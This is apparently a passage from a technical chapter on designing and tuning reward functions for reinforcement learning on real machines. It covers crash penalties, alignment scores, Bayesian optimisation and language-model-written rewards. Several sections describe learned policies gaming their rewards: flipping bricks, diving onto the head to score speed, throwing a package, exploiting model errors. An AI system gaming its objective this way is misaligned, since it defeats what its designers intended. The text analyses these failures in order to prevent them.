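Suppose staying parked earns 0, a successful drive earns 10 and a crash earns −40. If $p$ is the probability that a drive succeeds, driving and staying parked earn the same on average when $0 = 10p - 40(1-p)$, which gives $p = 0.8$. A car that crashes on just under one trip in five therefore earns more on average than a parked car.

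The designer can also start from an acceptable crash rate $q$ and solve for the penalty, which is $10(1-q)/q$:

| Highest acceptable crash rate | Penalty for a crash |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 5 trips | 40 |
| 1 in 100 | 990 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99,990 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 999,990 |

If a success earns 10, most people would probably not think to set the penalty for a crash at a million. They may find it easier to say how many crashes they would accept.

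The two driving rewards that ranked the crash correctly both failed this check. One, for crossing a junction, gives 0.8 for a successful crossing, −1 for waiting until time runs out and −10.1 for a crash, so crossing scores better on average than waiting unless more than about one trip in six ends in a crash. The stricter reward allows a crash about every kilometre, and none of the nine rewards required safer driving than that. Knox and colleagues estimate that a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 travels about 2,000 times that distance between crashes. The distances are rough because they depend on the assumed length of a trip, which was only 40 metres for the strictest reward, but an error in that length is unlikely to account for a factor of 2,000.

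The same calculation works for any machine with a safe default. Suppose a learned heating controller saves €20 a day compared with the old rules, and a breakdown costs €5,000. A reward in euros favours the learned controller as long as it causes fewer than one breakdown in 251 days. If the owner finds that rate shocking, the €5,000 figure must be missing something, such as the cost of a stopped production line.

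A designer can also put a dollar value on injury. Knox and colleagues point out that the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If each trip is worth $10 to its passenger, a reward function using that value breaks even at one death in about 1.16 million trips. A regulator may well reject that death rate, but can see it and argue about it.

### Can a machine learn with a penalty of a million?

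Such a large penalty can prevent learning. Suppose an early policy completes 90% of its drives. With a penalty of 40, the average reward for driving is $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 40 = 5$, so the learner keeps driving and gets more practice. With a penalty of 1,000,000, the average is about −100,000. Staying parked then gives a higher reward than driving, so the learner stops driving and never improves.

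Knox and colleagues reply that the task reward should describe the task, regardless of how skilled the current policy is. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives well, or using shaping that is guaranteed not to change the optimal policy. The designer could also start training with a small collision penalty and gradually raise it to its true value. The small penalty then counts as temporary shaping, and the final policy is trained on the true penalty.

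This answer is reasonable in principle, but Knox and colleagues leave testing it to future work. On real equipment, collisions will happen while the penalty is small unless a person or a filter prevents them.

A large penalty can't guarantee safety by itself either. A policy that crashes once in 10,000 drives and one that crashes once in 100,000 will probably both complete 1,000 practice drives without a crash, so their average returns will look the same. The penalty specifies how bad a crash is, but the learner has almost no data on how often crashes happen. For rare disasters, the designer still needs limits like those in the cooling trials.

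The learning program can also shrink the penalty without anyone noticing, because some programs clip every reward to a fixed range, often −1 to 1. Knox warns about this using the example of a reward of 1 for arriving and −1,000,000 for a collision. After clipping, the collision reward is only −1, so a policy that crashes on every second trip averages 0 instead of a large negative reward.

### A score for agreement

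One failed comparison shows that a reward is wrong, but it doesn't help much in choosing between two imperfect rewards. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduced a score for this purpose, the *trajectory alignment coefficient*. A person ranks pairs of trajectories, and the program counts how often the returns agree:

$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}.$$

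Here $P$ is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they rank in opposite orders. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The score runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

The driving example gives a small count. Take four prospects: arriving, staying parked, crashing, and a gamble with a 90% chance of arriving and a 10% chance of crashing. Suppose a person ranks them in the order arrive, stay parked, gamble, crash. Four prospects make six pairs. If arriving earns 10 and staying parked earns 0, the score depends on the reward for a crash:

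| Reward for a crash | Average return of the gamble | Pairs that agree | Pairs that disagree | Pairs tied by the reward | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 9 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.55 |
| −50 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| −100 | −1 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

With a crash penalty of 50, the only disagreement is that the reward function scores the gamble above staying parked. Raising the penalty to 100 fixes this and gives a perfect score, but still allows a crash on one trip in 11. The score covers only the pairs included in the check, so the designer should add gambles with a crash risk close to the acceptable level.

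This coefficient requires only the rankings, whereas other measures of reward quality compare the written reward with a known true one, which a designer doesn't have. Muslimani and colleagues also proved that adding a potential-based shaping reward leaves the score unchanged in endless tasks, provided the trajectories have the same distribution of starting states. For recordings that end, the designer has to either treat the final potential as described in the previous section or score the task reward without the shaping.

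### Eleven practitioners and a lunar lander

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the score helps people tune weights. Eleven practitioners, all with a master's degree or a doctorate, wrote a reward for Lunar Lander, a simulated task in which a craft should land between two flags. They chose eight weights, for distance, speed, tilt, leg contact, the use of each of two kinds of engine, crashes and safe landings.

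A domain expert had watched 148 pairs of video clips and picked the better clip in each. The participants saw 15 of these pairs. Whenever they changed a weight, the program recalculated the return of every clip, so all the participants could check whether the expert's preferred clip had the higher return. Six of the eleven participants also saw the alignment score.

Afterwards, the researchers trained policies on each person's final reward. Policies from the group with the score landed on the pad in 63% of attempts on average, compared with 20% for the group without it. The group with the score also reported about 30% lower workload. They made 44 revisions on average, compared with 50 in the other group. If each revision required a day of training on a real machine, 44 revisions would take about six weeks, but here each one required only a recalculation.

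The individual results are more mixed than the averages:

| Final alignment score | Participant saw the score | Landings on the pad |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.24 | no | 0% |
| 0.41 | no | 0% |
| 0.42 | yes | 0% |
| 0.61 | no | 0% |
| 0.62 | yes | 100% |
| 0.64 | no | 99% |
| 0.68 | no | 0% |
| 0.73 | yes | 17% |
| 0.75 | yes | 60% |
| 0.76 | yes | 100% |
| 0.81 | yes | 99% |

One person accounted for all of the second group's success. The groups had only five and six people, so one more lucky or unlucky reward would have changed the averages a lot, and the difference between 63% and 20% is weak evidence about the size of the benefit. The table is more useful for interpreting the score. All three rewards that scored below 0.5 failed completely, and all four above 0.7 produced at least some landings, but between 0.5 and 0.7 the score was a poor predictor of success.

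The reward that scored 0.73 gave 1,000 for a safe landing and nothing for anything else. It ranked most clips correctly, but the score doesn't measure how easy such a sparse reward is to learn from. The researchers trained all the final policies in simulation, so the study doesn't show how well rewards chosen this way work on hardware.

A designer can use the score to discard bad candidates. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) describes a system for a racing game. A language model writes many rewards, and the system scores them against stored preferences and trains policies only on the best. This filtering suits expensive hardware because the score doesn't have to identify the single best reward. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* also trains rewards to maximise a smooth version of the score, which is a form of learning from comparisons.

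### Finding trajectories to rank

The checks work only if the trajectories differ enough. The records of a plant that has run well for years contain hundreds of similar good days and hardly any bad ones. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) notes that collecting the missing bad behaviour can be unsafe or very expensive without a good simulator.

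An alternative is to compare imagined trajectories, each described only by the totals of its reward terms. A language model first proposes the terms and a plausible range for each total. A program then draws pairs of random totals within those ranges, such as a month with few critical hospital cases under a strict lockdown and a month with more cases under a lighter one. Someone picks the better of the two. Each pair differs in at most two terms, to make the choice easier.

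Many imagined trajectories are physically impossible, but they can still reveal what a person cares about. In tests on pandemic rules, insulin doses and motorway driving, this method matched or beat methods that collected real trajectories. But the preferences came from a known reward or a language model, so the tests don't show how reliably people can rank lists of totals. Imagined totals also can't reveal a faulty sensor or a mistake in the code that computes a term.

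If nobody has time to rank trajectories, a few good demonstrations can help. *PROF* (2025) scores a reward by how often expert demonstrations earn more than other recorded trajectories and more than versions with added noise. A designer could run a similar test by hand, for instance by shifting the final position in a recorded cup placement 5 cm off the shelf. The reward should be higher for the original than for the altered copy, though this test can't show whether the reward makes the right trade-off between two good demonstrations.

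People should rank whole runs rather than clips where they can. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) argues for this, even though ranking whole runs makes it harder to tell which part of a run led to the preference. A ten-minute clip of a water tank with its heater off, for example, leaves out the reheating that follows, so a person who allows for it may disagree with a sound reward function. Runs that start and end with the same amount of stored heat avoid this problem.

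The ranking should also reflect what happened, independently of the measurements used to compute the reward. The Lunar Lander expert saw only videos, with no rewards or other numbers. If an operator ranks days from the same temperature log that feeds the reward, a badly placed thermometer will distort both the ranking and the reward, and the score for their agreement will be high despite the error.

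### Behaviour that nobody has recorded

Suppose a designer has 1,000 recordings of an arm trying to stack one brick on another, and uses them to check the reward that led Popov and colleagues' arm to flip bricks. If no recording shows a flipped brick, that reward may rank them all correctly and pass the check.

Adding recordings from the same controller improves the check only slowly. If a behaviour doesn't appear in 1,000 independent runs, it probably occurs in fewer than 0.3% of that controller's runs. This estimate applies to the new policy only if that policy behaves like the old controller. Training favours whatever earns the most reward, so a behaviour that was almost absent from the records may appear in every attempt by the new policy.

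Recordings don't show how the machine behaves in states it has never visited. If the old rules always kept a buffer tank between 55 and 75 °C, the designer can calculate the reward at 90 °C, but the recordings don't show what would happen to the pumps or the fuel bill at that temperature.

A partial remedy is to imagine how the reward could be exploited. For each term, the designer thinks of the easiest way to earn it without doing the task, writes that down as an imaginary trajectory, and calculates its return. It helps to ask someone who did not write the reward to do this too. Like staged failures, the method covers only the tricks that somebody thinks of.

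### The written reward as evidence

Since no check covers everything, a machine could be more careful wherever its reward is untested. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and interpret it in the light of the situations the designer had in mind. Their method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in those situations:

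$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, M) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, R_{w^*}(\xi_{\tilde w, M})\big).$$

Here $\tilde w$ is the written reward, $w^*$ is the true one, and $M$ is the environment the designer had in mind. The written reward produces the behaviour $\xi_{\tilde w, M}$ in that environment, $R_{w^*}$ is that behaviour's return under the true reward, and $\beta$ measures how reliable the designer is. The method then uses Bayes' rule to infer which true rewards would explain the one the designer wrote.

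Suppose a delivery robot can reach a door by 10 metres of path or 4 metres of lawn. The written reward charges 1 per metre, or 5 per metre on grass, so the path costs 10, the lawn costs 20, and the robot takes the path. To keep the sum short, let $\beta = 1$ and suppose the designer could have written only one other reward, which would have sent the robot across the lawn. If grass really costs 5 per metre, the probability that the designer writes the path reward is

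$$\frac{e^{-10}}{e^{-10} + e^{-20}} \approx 0.99995.$$

If the true penalty for grass is only 1 per metre, crossing the lawn has a total penalty of 4, and the probability falls to $e^{-10}/(e^{-10}+e^{-4}) \approx 0.002$. The written reward is therefore strong evidence that the designer wants to protect the grass.

The written reward provides no evidence about the penalty for ice, because the designer's yard had no ice. Both candidate rewards produce the same behaviour there whatever the true penalty is, so the probabilities the robot assigns to different ice penalties do not change. Suppose another yard offers a 10-metre path or a 4-metre short cut over ice. The written reward gives ice a penalty of 1 per metre, as it does all ground that isn't grass, so a robot following it crosses the ice. A robot that assigns equal probability to ice penalties of 1 and 100 per metre calculates an expected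 penalty of 202 for the short cut and 10 for the path, so it takes the path.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in experiments that this approach can reduce side effects and reward hacking. However, the robot will also avoid new surfaces that are safe. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a procedure for asking the user about such uncertain states.

The method needs more knowledge than many designers have. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) lists the rewards the designer could have chosen and the behaviour each would produce in the training environment. The robot also needs a model of the new environment to plan in it. A designer without such models can still write down the conditions the reward was meant for, such as outdoor temperatures from −5 to 30 °C, and hand control back to the old rules outside them.

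Interpreting rewards as evidence can also make them easier to write. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), designers write a separate reward for each environment, and the method combines them into a single reward for all the environments. A heating engineer could write one reward for January and another for July, without finding weights that suit both. Combining them this way would still require a model of the plant.

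### Searching for failures with a model

*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) describes a way to look for problems in a reward function before deployment. A program keeps a set of possible true rewards that would explain what the designer has written so far. It searches many possible environments and proposes the one where the designer's next revision should narrow that set most. The designer sees how the machine would behave there and revises the reward.

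Fourteen robotics experts tried this on a simplified simulation of a car merging into the left lane, revising a six-term reward over four rounds. The proposed environments led to rewards that caused fewer violations, such as collisions and driving off the road, than environments chosen at random or for having the most obstacles close to the car. Some of the best test cases looked easy. In one, the car crashed on a nearly empty road with two other cars. Others produced near misses that broke none of the seven rules in the evaluation, so a search for rule violations alone would not have found them.

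The program has to predict behaviour for every candidate reward in every candidate environment, so 100 of each means 10,000 planning problems per round. He and Dragan say the method needs either known dynamics, a simulator or a learned model, as well as a realistic range of environments to search. A designer who has only recordings therefore cannot use it.

A rough model can still expose gross faults, such as a heater that never comes on, and the designer can confirm a fault by comparing hand-calculated returns for the faulty trajectory and a better one. Where no model exists, the designer can search over questions instead of environments. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues choose the pairs of imagined trajectories whose ranking varies most across the weights that are still plausible. If the answers so far put the cost of each degree of shortfall between €1 and €4, the next question could be whether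 the owner would pay €10 to avoid a 4-degree shortfall. A yes would raise the lower limit to €2.50, and a no would reduce the upper limit to €2.50.

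## Tuning a reward function when every trial uses the real system

A designer can rule out a bad reward function by checking it on paper or against recordings, but has to train a policy to see what a learner will do with one that passes. Without a simulator, every training run uses the real machine.

Suppose a reward has four weights and the designer wants to try five values of each, which makes $5^4 = 625$ rewards. Runs with the same reward give different results, so the designer trains with each reward three times. At two hours a run, the search takes 3,750 machine hours, or about five months of running day and night.

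Guided tuning needs fewer trials, but it still takes a long time. The practitioners who tuned the lunar lander's reward with the help of an alignment score made 44 revisions on average. On a robot, 44 revisions would take 264 hours if each needed three two-hour runs. In a building where one comparison takes four weeks, they would take more than three years.

Even three runs may not be enough. Suppose the success rate varies between runs of the same reward with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The designer then needs about 16 runs of each reward to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two rewards. Three runs of each reliably reveal only differences of more than 20 points, so when two rewards are similar, which one looks better after three runs often depends on chance.

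### What experts do when trials are cheap

For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92% had used trial and error for their most recent reward. They then gave 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, more than half of them doctoral students, an hour to solve a small simulated task.

In this task, an agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry at every step unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The task metric is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent isn't hungry. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward for each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

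The task metric would have worked as the reward, because every available algorithm could learn from it. But 97% of participants added shaping, and 53% submitted a reward that failed to encode the task in at least one layout. The best policy was correct under 83% of the submitted rewards when food and water were in adjacent corners, but under only 47% when they were as far apart as possible. A participant who happened to test only on easy layouts would not have seen the problem.

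Many participants also *overfitted* their rewards, tuning them to one algorithm or its settings. Booth and colleagues looked at the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was correct in at least the easiest layout. Fifteen of them had dropped a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant dropped a reward that kept the agent fed for 138,092 steps over 5,000 training episodes. The reward they submitted kept it fed for 1,031 steps with the same algorithm.

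To see how common this is, Booth and colleagues trained a simple learner on 5,196 different rewards and ranked them by the task metric. They then changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked them again. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.07. A reward that beats another at the first discount factor has only about a 54% chance of beating it at the second. Other pairs of discount factors gave correlations of 0.04 and 0.12, and a change of learning rate gave 0.11. Most of the 5,196 rewards came from a grid of values that nobody would choose by hand, but the correlations were little better for 107 rewards that participants had written, ranging from −0.08 to 0.25 across pairs of four algorithms.

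### Good states that add up to bad behaviour

Most participants (83%) chose reward values by judging how good each state was. With this approach, the best state, being neither hungry nor thirsty, gets 1, the worst, being both, gets −1, and the other two get values in between. One of these participants gave 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty and −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry. The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though each value looks sensible on its own.

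The reason is that a learner maximises the total over many steps. Suppose food and water are nine steps apart, the longest distance on the smaller grid. A trip that goes well earns roughly this much:

| Part of the trip | Steps | Reward per step | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walk to the food, hungry | 9 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| Eat until thirsty | about 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Walk back, hungry and thirsty | 9 | −1 | −9 |
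| Whole trip | 28 | 0.13 | 3.7 |

An agent that stays at the water earns 0.3 on about 90% of steps and −1 on the other 10%, for an average of 0.17. Staying is therefore better than even a good trip to the food, and 61% of trips go badly because the agent gets thirsty before it arrives. Only 30% of participants ever mentioned that rewards accumulate. Writing out two trajectories and adding up their rewards would have revealed the mistake before any training.

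The study was limited to one small task with four numbers to choose, an hour per participant, and a task metric that was known exactly. Booth and colleagues also scored rewards by performance during training, so a reward that was slow to learn from could rank low even if the final policy was good. The size of the correlations may not carry over to robots, but the mistake about accumulation probably does, since people trained in the subject made it on a task much simpler than most real ones.

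Booth and colleagues changed the learner but not the physics, so they did not test what happens when a designer tunes a reward in a crude simulator and then trains on the real machine. Their results suggest that such a reward would often need retuning. Moving to hardware usually changes the learner as well as the physics, because many algorithms that work in simulators need far too many steps for a real robot. If changing the discount factor is enough to scramble the ranking of rewards, the best reward in the simulator may be only average on the machine. Using the same algorithm, discount factor and time step in the simulator and on the machine should reduce this risk.

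Booth and colleagues recommend writing two reward functions, one that defines the task and one that serves as a setting of the learning algorithm. The designer can then retune the second for a new machine or algorithm without changing the first.

### Letting a program choose the next trial

When trials are expensive, a program can choose which weights to try. The usual method is *Bayesian optimisation*, which fits a statistical model of how the weights affect a measured cost. Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, reviewed 110 studies that used it on hardware. The basic procedure is short:

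1. Run a few trials with different weights. Stenger and colleagues suggest four more trials than there are weights.
2. Fit a Gaussian process, a model that gives a predicted cost $\mu$ and an uncertainty $\sigma$ for any set of weights. The uncertainty is small close to weights already tried and larger elsewhere.
3. Pick the next weights, for example those with the lowest value of $\mu - \beta\sigma$, where $\beta$ controls how strongly the search favours the unknown.
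4. Run the trial, add the result to the data and repeat from step 2.

Suppose $\beta = 2$. One set of weights has a predicted cost of 10 with an uncertainty of 1, and another has a predicted cost of 12 with an uncertainty of 3. Subtracting twice the uncertainty from each predicted cost gives 8 and 6, so the program tries the second set, whose predicted cost is higher but whose actual cost could be lower.

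Marco, Hennig and colleagues (2016), in *Automatic LQR Tuning Based on Gaussian Process Global Optimization*, used this approach on a robot arm balancing a pole. The program computed a linear-quadratic regulator from a rough model and a set of weights, the arm balanced the pole for two minutes, and the program recorded the cost. The program varied these weights between trials and used them only to compute the controller. It calculated the recorded cost with a separate, fixed set of weights that described what the team wanted.

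If the model had been perfect, the two sets of weights would have been equal. On the real arm, the best controller came from quite different weights. The weight on the pole's angular speed, for example, fell from 100 to 0.5, although the team cared about angular speed as much as before. The tuned weights were partly making up for errors in the model, so another team shouldn't treat them as a measure of what matters.

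Tuning two weights took five starting trials and 20 more, and cut the cost by 32%. The team then fitted a pole twice as long without correcting the model. The first controller was unstable, but the search still found a good one in 20 trials. Tuning four weights took 46 trials and cut the cost by a further 32%.

Unstable controllers kept appearing until late in the four-weight search. The team stopped those trials and gave each a fixed cost chosen by hand. They restarted the search twice to adjust this cost and the statistical model's settings, so the count of 46 leaves out some of the work.

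These trials were short because no policy had to be trained during them. Fifty two-minute trials take less than two hours. If each set of weights needed six hours of training, 46 trials would take 276 hours, slightly more time than the 44 guided revisions. Bayesian optimisation therefore saves the most time when the program can compute a controller from the weights, and much less when it has to train a new policy for each set.

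Recent searches on hardware used similar numbers of trials. *Fine-Tuning of Neural Network Approximate MPC without Retraining via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) reports satisfactory performance after 20 experiments, with a neural network that replaces a slower planning controller. *Bayesian Optimization Parameter Tuning Framework for a Lyapunov Based Path Following Controller* (2025) used 32 trials on a real vehicle. Results stayed poor until about trial 25, and the best came in trial 31, so stopping after 20 trials would have been too soon. Designers who have a good simulator run far more trials. *Bayesian Optimization for Automatic Tuning of Torque-Level Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2025) used 200 on a digital copy of a robot arm, and *TurboMPC* (2026) used more than 256 simulated trials before the chosen weights beat hand-tuned ones on a real racing vehicle.

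Shorter trials also help. *Early Stopping Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning* (2025) used a rig of three connected water tanks to test a method that ends poor trials early. For example, suppose a trial's total penalty can never decrease. If the best trial so far totalled 100 over ten minutes and the current one has already reached 100 after three, the current trial can't beat it in the remaining seven minutes.

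Noise in the measured cost can lead to choosing the wrong weights at the end of tuning. *PRISM* (2026), which tunes cost weights for a two-armed robot, returns the weights with the lowest observed cost. But if 20 sets of weights were equally good, the lowest observed cost would still be almost two standard deviations of the noise below the average. Stenger and colleagues recommend choosing the tried weights with the lowest *predicted* cost, because the prediction also uses results from trials with similar weights.

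Some versions of the method try to avoid dangerous settings by starting from weights known to be safe and expanding the search only where the statistical model predicts safety. Their safety guarantee depends on assumptions about how quickly the cost and the limits change, which are hard to verify on an unknown machine. Stenger and colleagues cite a racing study that broke its safety limits because the model's settings were wrong. Most of the hardware studies they reviewed also tuned fewer than ten parameters, so the evidence doesn't cover rewards with dozens of terms.

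Bayesian optimisation also needs a cost to measure. If that cost is energy alone, it may select a controller that does nothing, so the designer has to add a limit on tracking error. Stenger and colleagues concede that in some applications the method only replaces tuning the controller with tuning the cost function.

### Asking the operator which trial was better

An operator who can't write down a cost may still be able to say which of two trials went better. A program can search using only these answers. It assumes that each set of weights $x$ has a hidden quality $f(x)$ and that the operator judges it with some noise $\sigma$, so that

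$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \Phi\left(\frac{f(x_A) - f(x_B)}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If A is better by exactly $\sigma$, the operator picks it about 76% of the time. The program estimates $f$ from all the answers so far and proposes a new set of weights to compare with the current favourite.

Menn, Stenger and Trimpe (2026), in *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback*, added a button for crashes. When the operator presses it, the program records that the trial lost to every successful one, which steers the search away from similar settings. In tests on artificial functions this reduced crashes by up to 63%. They then tuned three real robots:

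| Task | Settings tuned | Trials | Trials marked as crashes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small drone doing a backflip (three people, one search each) | 2 | 15 per person | 2 or 3 per person |
| Pendulum swinging upright | 3 | 20 | 8 |
| The same pendulum with a 5 g weight | 3 | 20 | 6 |
| Balancing robot steered in a figure of eight | 4 | 20 | 4 |
| Balancing robot steered over a ramp | 4 | 20 | 3 |

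Some of these "crashes" were trials the operator merely disliked, for example because the turn on the ramp was too slow. A pendulum search took about 15 minutes, compared with 5 minutes for trying random settings without a person. Without the added weight, 4 of the 20 swing-ups failed, compared with 8 for the same method without the crash button and 9 for random settings. Each figure comes from a single search, so part of the difference may be luck.

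The three people tuning the drone ended up with different flips, one small, one round and one fast. No single cost function would have suited all of them. Tuning to individual preference is convenient when the operator is also the customer, but an owner who wants one policy for a whole fleet has to decide whose judgement to follow.

The method also works best when a trial is short enough to watch. A person can compare two backflips in seconds, but can't remember four weeks of heating well enough to compare them with the previous four. The building's operator would have to compare summaries instead, such as the gas bill and the number of complaints. Twenty four-week trials would also take a year and a half. *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data* (2026) proposes a search that uses both measured numbers and pairwise choices, which would suit a plant that can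 meter energy but not comfort.

### Rehearsing in a model learned from logs

A designer with plenty of records can use them to build a substitute for a simulator. A program learns to predict the next sensor readings from the current ones and the controller's action. The designer then trains a policy inside this model for each candidate reward and checks how the policy behaves. This takes computing time but no time on the real machine, so the designer can test dozens of rewards.

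However, small prediction errors build up. Suppose a tank is 40 °C warmer than its room and loses 1% of that difference in each step, but the learned model predicts a loss of 0.8%. After one step the prediction is off by only 0.08 °C, so the model looks excellent in a one-step test. After 100 steps it is off by 3.3 °C. A reward that penalizes lukewarm water at the end of the day is affected by this larger error.

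A policy may also learn to exploit the model's errors, as it can with an inaccurate simulator. Stenger and colleagues note that methods of this kind can save data but depend strongly on the model's accuracy, which is itself difficult to achieve. Using logs from a single controller adds another weakness. In the commercial cooling trials, the first networks trained on such logs had learned almost nothing about the effect of the settings.

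Two tests are worth doing before trusting such a model. The first is to run the existing controller in the model and check whether the return matches the recorded one over a period not used for fitting. The second is to check whether the model correctly ranks two controllers that have both run on the plant. A model that fails the second test can't rank rewards either, because ranking rewards means comparing the policies they produce.

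A model that passes can reveal large faults within the range of the logs but, like any rough simulator, can't be used to judge small differences between weights. The designer can also combine it with hardware trials. Stenger and colleagues describe versions of Bayesian optimisation that use many trials in a rough model and a few on hardware, and treat the hardware results as more accurate.

### Rewards written by language models

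Language models can write reward functions as program code, and the best-known method for this trains hundreds of policies per task. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *EUREKA*, gave GPT-4 a description of the task and the simulator's source code without its reward. Their program, Eureka, then worked like this:

1. The language model writes 16 reward functions.
2. The program trains a policy on each one that runs without errors, and scores the policies on the task metric.
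3. It takes the best reward and lists how each of its terms changed during training.
4. The language model reads this list and writes 16 new versions, which may have different weights, formulas or terms.

One search repeats this cycle five times, and Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, for up to $5 \times 5 \times 16 = 400$ training runs. The resulting rewards beat expert-written ones on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. At two hours a run, 400 runs would take a real robot 800 hours, even if each reward got only one run.

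Policies that scored well on the task metric did not always behave well. In a simulated task where a humanoid robot had to push a package gently to a target, a reward from Eureka led the robot to throw the package. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) reports this failure and describes a system that splits the instruction into subtasks. A model that can interpret video then watches each trained policy, scores every subtask and describes what went wrong, and the system designs the next rewards to address those problems. On the humanoid tasks, this produced behaviour closer to the instructions than Eureka's, with a similar success rate, although the closeness was itself judged by a language model.

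The Reward Design Agent trains fewer policies, 20 or 40 in one search. But each humanoid policy took 10 million steps, which would take nearly six days on a robot that acts 20 times a second, so 40 policies would take almost eight months. The tabletop policies took 50 million steps each, so 20 of them would take about a year and seven months at the same rate. A more data-efficient algorithm would shorten this, but the search would still need a training run for each reward function it tries.

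Without a simulator, the designer loses the step that chose between the rewards, but a language model can still draft them. Instead of source code, it can work from a list of the sensors, their units and the limits on each setting, as long as it uses only quantities that the machine can measure. The designer can still check the drafts for coding errors and rank them against recorded trajectories. After a real training run, the designer can give the language model the history of each reward term and an operator's description of what the machine did.

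A designer could therefore ask for 16 drafts, discard most of them using recordings and train two on the machine. This gives a second opinion on a hand-written reward with only two training runs. It is much weaker than the published methods, which got their results by training on every working draft, and neither Ma and colleagues' paper nor the Reward Design Agent paper tested it.

### Robots that learned with a short reward

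Some robots have learned quickly on hardware with a reward that fits on one line, so tuning a reward on hardware does not always require clever methods, despite the difficulties described above.

Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022), in *A Walk in the Park*, trained a four-legged robot to walk in about 20 minutes, with no earlier training in simulation. Its reward had two terms:

$$r = r_v - 0.1\,\omega^2.$$

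The first term, $r_v$, is 1 when the robot's forward speed lies between the target and twice the target, and lower outside that range. The second penalises the turning rate, $\omega$. The robot learned in all four runs on flat ground, and also on a mattress, bark mulch, a lawn and a hiking trail. Earlier projects had used rewards with ten or more terms to get a natural gait.

Even this reward needed a correction on the real robot. It first measured forward speed along the robot's own body, and the robot learned to dive onto its head, because a body pointing at the ground moves "forward" as it falls. Smith and colleagues changed the reward to measure speed along the ground. The speed sensor used outdoors consistently read too low, but the robot still learned to walk. An error that still scores good steps above bad ones does much less harm than one that rewards a fall.

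The short reward depended on other design choices. The policy chose target positions for the joints, a standard controller moved the joints there, and the program kept the targets within a narrow range around a standing pose. This limit replaced some of the reward terms that other designers use, such as penalties for wild leg movements. In simulation, the robot made no progress without the limit. Smith and colleagues also used the simulator to choose the learning algorithm and joint damping, which saved hardware trials even though the robot did all its learning in the real world.

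Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Ant*, used an even simpler reward for a small four-legged robot that costs about $2,200. An overhead webcam tracks its position $p_t$, and the reward is the distance it has moved in the current target direction $u$:

$$r_t = (p_t - p_{t-1})^\top u.$$

When the robot moves outside a circle on the floor, the program points $u$ back towards the centre, so nobody has to carry it back to the start. The robot learned to walk in about an hour.

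As long as the direction stays the same, these rewards add up to $(p_N - p_0)^\top u$, the net distance travelled. The positions in between cancel, as they do with a potential, so rocking back and forth earns nothing overall. Lupu and colleagues left out the reward terms for staying upright, gentle actions and low contact forces that are used for the popular simulated robot on which the Open Ant is modelled. Contact forces are also hard to measure on hardware.

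The same reward worked with two very different learning algorithms, a small counterexample to the overfitting that Booth and colleagues found. A reward with one term has no relative weights to tune to a particular algorithm, although its overall scale can still affect learning.

Fast learning also shortens reward tuning. At 20 minutes a run, 44 revisions with three runs each take 44 hours instead of 264. Even a search over 40 rewards, as in the Reward Design Agent, would take about 13 hours with one run each, although the robot would be falling for much of that time. Smith and colleagues list several earlier robots that learned to walk on hardware in one to two hours, including one of the same type that took about an hour using a learned dynamics model. For these robots, better learning algorithms did more to make reward tuning practical than better ways of choosing rewards did.

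A reward for walking is unusually easy to specify. Progress is a single physical quantity, a camera or an onboard sensor can measure it, and it changes within a second of the action that causes it. Every small improvement earns more reward, so the learner doesn't have to wait for a rare success. The owner also has little to trade off, at least in a laboratory where noise, energy use and wear hardly matter. The commercial cooling trials had a similarly short reward, but only because the team had set limits on everything except energy instead of including it in the reward.

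Falls also have to do little damage and be easy to recover from. A small four-legged robot falls a short way onto foam or grass and gets up again, using a recovery policy that Smith and colleagues took from earlier work. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* adds that two-legged robots are also harder to train on hardware because the disturbances they most need to survive are rare. A robot that practises for 20 minutes on a quiet lawn may never be pushed from the side. If it isn't, it collects no data on how to avoid a fall after a push, however well the designer has written the penalty for falling.

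## Learning the reward from demonstrations, success examples and comparisons

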